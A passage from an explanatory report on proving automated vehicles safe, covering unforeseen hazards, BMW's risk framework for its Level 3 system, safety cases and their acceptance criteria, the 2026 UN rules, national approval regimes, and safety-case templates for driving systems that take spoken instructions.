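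This argument depends on how surprises are distributed, and Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail" in the slides. The Good-Turing estimate could help determine the distribution. With 100 types, almost none would have occurred exactly once after a billion miles. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its type, so about 99% of future surprises would be of a new type. A maker could therefore provide useful evidence by publishing how many of its recent failures repeat an earlier one, as long as it does not define the types so narrowly that every failure counts as new.

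In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise industry standards for concentrating on identified hazards even though cars drive in an open world. Engineers can reduce the risk from unidentified hazards in several ways.

One is redundancy, which can help even against causes nobody foresaw, provided they do not affect every sensor at once.

Another option is to restrict the ODD. On a motorway in slow traffic, a car meets few pedestrians and no oncoming vehicles, and most collisions happen at low speed. The restriction removes whole groups of unforeseen scenarios without anyone having to list them, but it also limits how useful the car is.

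Makers can also monitor their cars in service and fix a problem when it first occurs. In Koopman's example, monitoring would work well if there were 100 types of surprise but badly if there were 100,000, because each type would then recur too rarely for fixing it to matter much. For surprises that rare, the car needs a response that works without knowing the type, such as slowing down or asking for help. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance an "unlikely hero" but wants companies to take its effectiveness more seriously. Remote assistants can give wrong answers, as one did about the school bus in Austin.

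Some surprises affect many cars at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that turns off every traffic light in a city. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 fail at the same time. The risk sum would give the same average for 20 failures spread over a year, but simultaneous failures could overwhelm the remote staff and block emergency vehicles.

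### The framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed the system and justified its release. The numbers in the paper's examples were chosen to explain the method and are not BMW's real figures.

The target is a positive risk balance, which means the average injury rate must be lower with the system switched on than with human driving. BMW applies this separately to injuries of any severity, severe or fatal injuries, and deaths, with an additional safety factor. In the example, human driving leads to 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. The system's rate leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so the human rate should leave out the equivalent collisions.

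The team identifies hazards by combining traffic scenarios with things the car might do wrong. It uses PEGASUS's six-layer model, diagrams of the intended behaviour and data from the road. Like Graubohm and colleagues, the team ignores causes at this stage to keep the list of hazards short, though Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list.

The team then deals with each hazard in one of three ways:

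- **Accept it.** A tree could fall between the car and the vehicle ahead. Even if the car never reacted, this would cause about 0.0006 severe injuries per million hours, a small part of the allowed total.
- **Change the product.** If safe automatic lane changes would require an unrealistically low failure rate, the team removes the function.
- **Write a safety requirement.** The vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane, and the BMW has to brake for it.

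The partly blocked lane scenario occurs once every 50 hours. If the car never braked, one encounter in ten would be fatal. The team allows this scenario one death per billion hours, so the car can fail in at most 1 of every 2 million encounters. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 2 million runs without a failure.

Redundancy makes the number of tests manageable. The camera, lidar and radar each have their own channel, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three request it. This also prevents a single false detection from causing needless braking. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, the channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1) / (tests + 2), so that a channel with no misses does not count as perfect. The results are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the channels fail independently,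 the chance that at least two miss the obstacle is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Testing the whole car would take about 90,000 runs without a failure to give the same estimate. That estimate is still about 22 times the permitted 1 in 2 million. To meet the limit, each channel would need about 2,450 tests without a miss, which is feasible on a track.

But the channels may not fail independently. Radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background. If a shared cause like this made two channels fail in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the car would fail about ten times as often as calculated. A series of 1,000 tests would have about a 10% chance of including even one such case.

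Werling and colleagues therefore look for conditions that affect several parts of the car. They plan track experiments that vary conditions together, because changing one at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. In an example with artificial data, 96 runs covering all combinations of four factors showed that the angle of the obstructing car mattered, while 100 runs that changed one factor at a time did not. The team combines the track results with data from customers' cars and a model of injuries in a Bayesian network.

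It then draws random cases from the network and simulates them. For the partly blocked lane, 100,000 cases gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together. In the simulation, the car's own speed contributed most to the risk. Lowering the system's top speed would have made it much less useful, so the team limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane, where obstructing cars usually come from. Engineers repeat this process until the total for all scenarios meets the target.

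After release, a team examines every emergency manoeuvre in which a car stops itself, and BMW can switch the system off on stretches of road where such stops cluster. Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing as expected, but give no figures. Outsiders can therefore check the reasoning but not whether the system achieved a positive risk balance.

Several steps also depend on judgement:

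| Step | What the data provide | What experts decide |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the target | Accident statistics | The safety factor and each scenario's share of the allowed risk |
| Listing hazards | Situations recorded so far | Which other scenarios to include |
| Building the network | Measured effects of the tested conditions | Which conditions to test and where to draw arrows |
| Combining the sensors | Misses by each channel | Whether the remaining failures are independent |
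| Allowing for software errors | No accepted failure rate | Which development methods make errors rare enough |

The last row means that the calculated risk leaves out software bugs. BMW follows the methods in ISO 26262 and relies on experience that these methods make bugs rare enough. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, also does a probabilistic risk assessment and compares the results with human driving. It uses a search tool to find edge cases for the assessment.

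### Estimating performance by situation

A single failure rate can hide conditions in which a component performs badly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate a component's performance separately in each. To get an overall figure, they weight the results by how often each situation occurs. When new data come in, they update only the estimates for situations that the data may have come from.

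They tried this on an object detector and a public set of driving images. The table shows how well it detected people.

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The estimates use the same formula as Werling and colleagues' sensor example, so 5 out of 22 becomes 25%. With so few observations, the true rate in fog could plausibly be between about 10% and 44%. Even the top of that range is well below the overall rate, which hardly reflects fog because the data contain so little of it. Herd and colleagues suggest either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data in them first.

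The uncertainty may be larger still, because several of the 22 people could appear in the same image and be hard to detect for the same reason. The rates also apply to single images, so they do not measure what share of pedestrians a moving car with tracking software would miss. To use these results in the risk sum, engineers would need to know how often the detector misses a pedestrian for long enough to delay braking.

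Herd and colleagues argue that a single statistical model of a whole driving system is fragile and usually infeasible, so they estimate each component separately. Werling and colleagues model the whole chain from sensors to injuries, but only for one hazard scenario at a time and within a narrow ODD. Separate estimates are easier to update, but they leave out failures that several components share. The CUBICS study does not yet combine components.

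Dividing the ODD more finely also leaves less data for each situation. The images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The formula gives a detection rate of 33%, which comes almost entirely from the starting assumption that success and failure are equally likely. Labelling errors matter most in such sparse situations. The researchers deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy dawn, and mislabelling even a small share made the detector look noticeably better in fog.

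## How the evidence becomes a safety case and an approval

BMW's engineers had to judge which hazards to include and whether three sensors fail independently before they could calculate a risk. Anyone who approves a car based on such a calculation needs to see those judgements too, so makers present their results and assumptions together in a safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Other industries used safety cases long before car makers did. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205*, a British rule for military aircraft, describes a safety case as one or more claims, an explicit argument and a body of evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles". The evidence might be a test report, and the argument is the reasoning that links the report to the claim.

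Makers start with a claim about the whole car and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. Many diagram the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows the claims, the reasoning that connects them, the evidence, and the context in which the claims apply.

The table shows a fragment of an invented safety case for the hidden pedestrian. The car is the one from the earlier stopping-distance calculation.

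| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 40 km/h, the car stops for a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres or more ahead. |
| Context | City streets, wet or dry |
| Evidence | In 30 track runs at 40 km/h with a gap of 15 metres, the car always stopped before it reached the dummy. |
| Argument | These are the highest speed and the shortest gap that the claim allows, so a car that passes here should also pass the easier cases. |
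| Assumption | The car detects a real pedestrian as early as it detects the dummy. |
| Challenge | All 30 runs took place on a dry road. |

Safety engineers call a challenge like this a defeater. This one succeeds because the car needs 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h on a wet road, so the claim is false as written. The maker could exclude wet roads from the ODD, or limit the car to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles in the wet, a speed from which it needs about 13 metres to stop. But the safety case would then need a further claim, with its own evidence, that the car can tell when a road is wet.

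Other defeaters weaken the evidence without showing that the claim is false. If the dummy started late in ten of the runs, the car may still be able to stop in time, but those ten runs no longer help to show it.

A fragment like this supports only a small part of the claim about the whole car. The structure is useful because it shows what each claim depends on. If engineers later find that the car detects real pedestrians more slowly than dummies, they can trace which claims relied on the assumption that it detects both equally quickly.

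### UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and Waymo's method

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases for driverless vehicles and similar products. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards, faults and common mistakes, and a maker has to address each one or explain why it does not apply. It requires an independent assessment of the case but sets no maximum crash rate and no driving test. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are in service. For the hidden pedestrian, one indicator could be how often a car stops with less than half a metre to spare.

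ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating systems at Levels 3 and 4. It covers more of the development process than UL 4600, which concentrates on whether the finished safety argument is complete, so a maker can use both. ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full ISO standard.

Neither document specifies how safe a company's car has to be. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo decides this. The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Under that claim, Waymo separates hazards that come from the design of the vehicle and its software, from the way the car behaves in traffic, and from running the service. The company sets acceptance criteria for these hazards and reviews new software against them before release. It considers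 the total predicted risk as well as performance in particular situations. Waymo has not published the full case with its evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

### Four acceptance criteria that can disagree

A safety case needs an acceptance criterion, and makers and regulators mostly use one of four:

- Positive risk balance means that the car causes less harm on average than human driving.
- The careful-driver criterion requires the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human.
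- "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from British safety law, requires every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
- Absence of unreasonable risk is the broadest, and a maker can use any of the other three to define what it counts as unreasonable.

Suppose that human drivers and an ADS each drive 100 million km on the same streets, with these invented results:

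| People injured | Average human drivers | Careful human drivers | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pedestrians | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 |

The ADS has a positive risk balance because it injures half as many people as average drivers do. If a regulator applies the careful-driver criterion to each scenario, the ADS fails because it injures four times as many hidden pedestrians as careful drivers would. If the regulator compares only the totals, the ADS passes that criterion too. Pedestrians might well object, because the streets have become safer overall but more dangerous for them.

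Suppose a software update would slow the car beside parked vans and prevent 12 of those 20 injuries. The update costs £1 million, and the regulator values each prevented injury at £100,000, for a total benefit of £1.2 million. Under ALARP, the maker has to install it, however well the car already compares with human drivers. With the update, the ADS would still injure 8 hidden pedestrians, compared with 5 for careful drivers, so it could meet ALARP and still fail the careful-driver criterion in that scenario.

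One way to deal with such conflicts is to require more than one criterion. In *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Adler and colleagues propose dividing the case for a safety-critical AI component into two main claims. The first is that the component meets a numerical target with a stated level of confidence. The second is that the measures taken during its development and use have made the risk from its failures as low as reasonably practicable. The maker in the example could then not use a good total to justify leaving out the update.

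### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for driverless systems, because two treaties govern vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also suits countries without such approval, including the United States, and takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start incorporating the GTR or explain in writing why it cannot.

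Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the older treaty's members of the regulation on 30 July 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notification.

The main requirements, as Connected Automated Driving and NHTSA summarise them, are similar in both texts:

| Part of the rules | What the manufacturer has to do |
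|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety through set processes, from development to the end of service |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the test environments are credible |
| Safety case | Demonstrate that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk |
| Monitoring in service | Keep checking how the cars perform and report the results |
| Data storage | Equip each vehicle to record safety-relevant data |

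An outside assessor audits the management system and reviews the safety case. The assessor may also run confirmatory tests, but under the draft GTR each country could choose whether to have them. Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

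Some requirements are still quite specific. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, quotes several from the early-2026 draft in its comments to NHTSA. For example, after a collision the car had to remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent". If the Cruise car in San Francisco had obeyed this rule, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. The Alliance objects that an agent may take a long time to arrive in some places.

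The draft also stated that the ADS's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance considers this unachievable because sensors have limits and other people behave unpredictably. A proposed explanation makes the rule easier to apply during approval. If the ADS has a collision in the maker's road tests or in confirmatory tests, the maker must analyse the root cause. If the ADS contributed, the maker cannot get approval until it shows what it changed, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor would therefore have to consider the same causal questions as a crash investigator.

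Makers are largely responsible for justifying how much testing they do. For tests of how the car responds when it can no longer continue normally, a European Commission proposal removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size and instead asks makers to explain their choice of scenarios and number of tests. A maker could argue that 20 tests are enough, although 20 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. An assessor who knows this can reject the argument, but cannot cite a number from the rules to support the decision.

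The rules apply two acceptance criteria, absence of unreasonable risk and the careful driver. The Alliance wants to rely on the first for now because nobody has defined a careful driver in measurable terms. That criticism is fair, but "unreasonable" is no easier to measure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the careful-driver criterion, and no approach would count as better than the others. The choice of approach could matter a great deal, because the driver models in de Gelder and Op den Camp's simulations differed widely.

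Monitoring in service is supposed to catch what the safety case missed. The European Commission has tested possible indicators on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These indicators are useful for spotting trends across a fleet, but most individual alarms would probably be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes.

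The first version of the rules does not address remote assistance. A maker can and should account for wrong answers from remote staff in its safety case, like the one in the Austin school bus incident, but the negotiators have not yet agreed on specific requirements.

### Approval in four jurisdictions

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards must be objective enough for them to do so. NHTSA does not approve an ADS before sale, although some states, including California, require permits. On 31 July 2026, the agency invited comments on new voluntary guidance, with a possible chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs for a year, so American makers will not be federally required to write a safety case for some time, if ever. NHTSA relies more on crash reports and recalls after deployment, and it has asked to extend mandatory crash reporting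 for another three years, with fewer details required (NHTSA, 2026).

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, automated driving is too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so the manufacturer must also provide documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk. As an example of an acceptance criterion, the regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, this is one death per 500 million km, which is less than a third of the death rate on American roads and too low for any company to demonstrate by test driving before launch.

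In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles. The government must write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that remains responsible for how it drives. The government's published target for the full system is the second half of 2027.

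China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that makers must run simulation, field and road tests. IGARR's *China* (2026), which describes the text as it stood in March, adds that assessors examine the safety case and run conformity tests on the vehicle. China's representative told the UN negotiators that the Chinese rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Chinese maker therefore has less freedom to decide what form its evidence takes.

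### Can makers judge their own cars?

The company that wants to sell the car writes the safety case for it. The company chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and decides which results to include. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion. She recommended that they look for ways the system is unsafe instead.

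In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, should have revealed the fire risk. The team that wrote it had left more than 40% of the hazards open. The team and its customer assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. A car maker with millions of uneventful test miles and a launch date could make the same mistake.

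A good assessor might catch such errors, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation writes that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft GTR. The Alliance opposes approval before deployment, so it has an interest in saying this, and it offers no survey of assessors' skills. Still, reviewing BMW's framework properly would take someone who understands sensor physics, injury statistics and Bayesian networks. The Alliance also points out that the draft GTR required an independent review of the case without stating what qualifications the reviewer needed or whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company.

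Limited access to evidence also makes assessment difficult. The Alliance wants makers to disclose only the minimum an assessment needs, because a safety case can reveal years of confidential engineering work. But an assessor often cannot know in advance which document contains the weak point. An assessor who sees only the evidence the maker selected could miss something as serious as the dragging in San Francisco, which California's regulators say Cruise did not disclose at their first meeting.

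Supporters of safety cases reply that the maker knows the system best. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defends the approach because it makes the operator, "who understands the system", responsible for finding and managing the risks instead of simply following rules. The authority's support is notable because the British government founded it in response to the Nimrod Review, in which Haddon-Cave severely criticised safety cases. He recommended making them shorter and better rather than abolishing them.

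A regulator can write a fixed test only for a danger it already knows about, and makers can tune their software to pass it. The test's benchmark may also be poor, like the simulated "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation 157. With a safety case, a regulator can at least ask why the maker believes its car can handle a situation that no official test covers. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the UN rules but calls them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

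There is little research on whether safety cases make systems safer, and most of it consists of case studies and expert opinion. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but Graydon and Holloway of NASA showed in 2017 that these can produce implausible results. A more informative experiment would plant errors in realistic safety cases and count how many the assessors find. Until someone does this for automated driving, regulators have good reason to run their own confirmatory tests and to pay somebody to look for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong. Both would work even if the manufacturer believed its car was safe.

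### Driving systems that take instructions in words

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and written or spoken instructions into driving actions and explanations in words. A passenger could tell such a car to overtake or reverse, and it might reverse even when somebody is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable templates for arguing that a car handles such instructions safely.

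Yu and colleagues' method, RAISE, begins with an extended hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The analysts list what the system is supposed to do, the situations it will meet and the harm that a dangerous instruction could cause in each. An ordinary HARA considers only hazards, but RAISE adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

They then use two templates, one to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, because an instruction such as "overtake" can be safe on an empty road but deadly when a lorry is coming the other way. The second template is needed because a car could satisfy the first by rejecting every instruction.

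Yu and colleagues applied RAISE to SimLingo, a VLA system that drives with a camera. They identified five system functions and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes and reversing, and used them to break the top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe, into smaller ones. The procedure ends with analysts searching the system's documents for evidence to support each of the smallest claims. Leveson's criticism applies here, because the published algorithm has no separate step for finding evidence against a claim. The researchers do expect unsupported claims to reveal what is still missing, and they plan to add templates for ambiguous and malicious instructions.

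VLA systems also make it harder to divide a safety case by component. BMW could test its sensor channels separately, whereas in an end-to-end system one model does everything from perception to decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, who derived the shuttle tests from STPA, welcomes the UN rules as "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). In October 2026, however, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements. It is concerned that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, which would also make it hard to find the root cause of a crash.

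The stated context in SimLingo's safety case is the CARLA simulator. Because Neurohr found a weakness with rain in CARLA, even passing every test there would not support a claim about wet roads. A company that wanted to use the same argument for a real car could keep the templates but would have to change the stated context and collect new evidence for every claim that depends on it.
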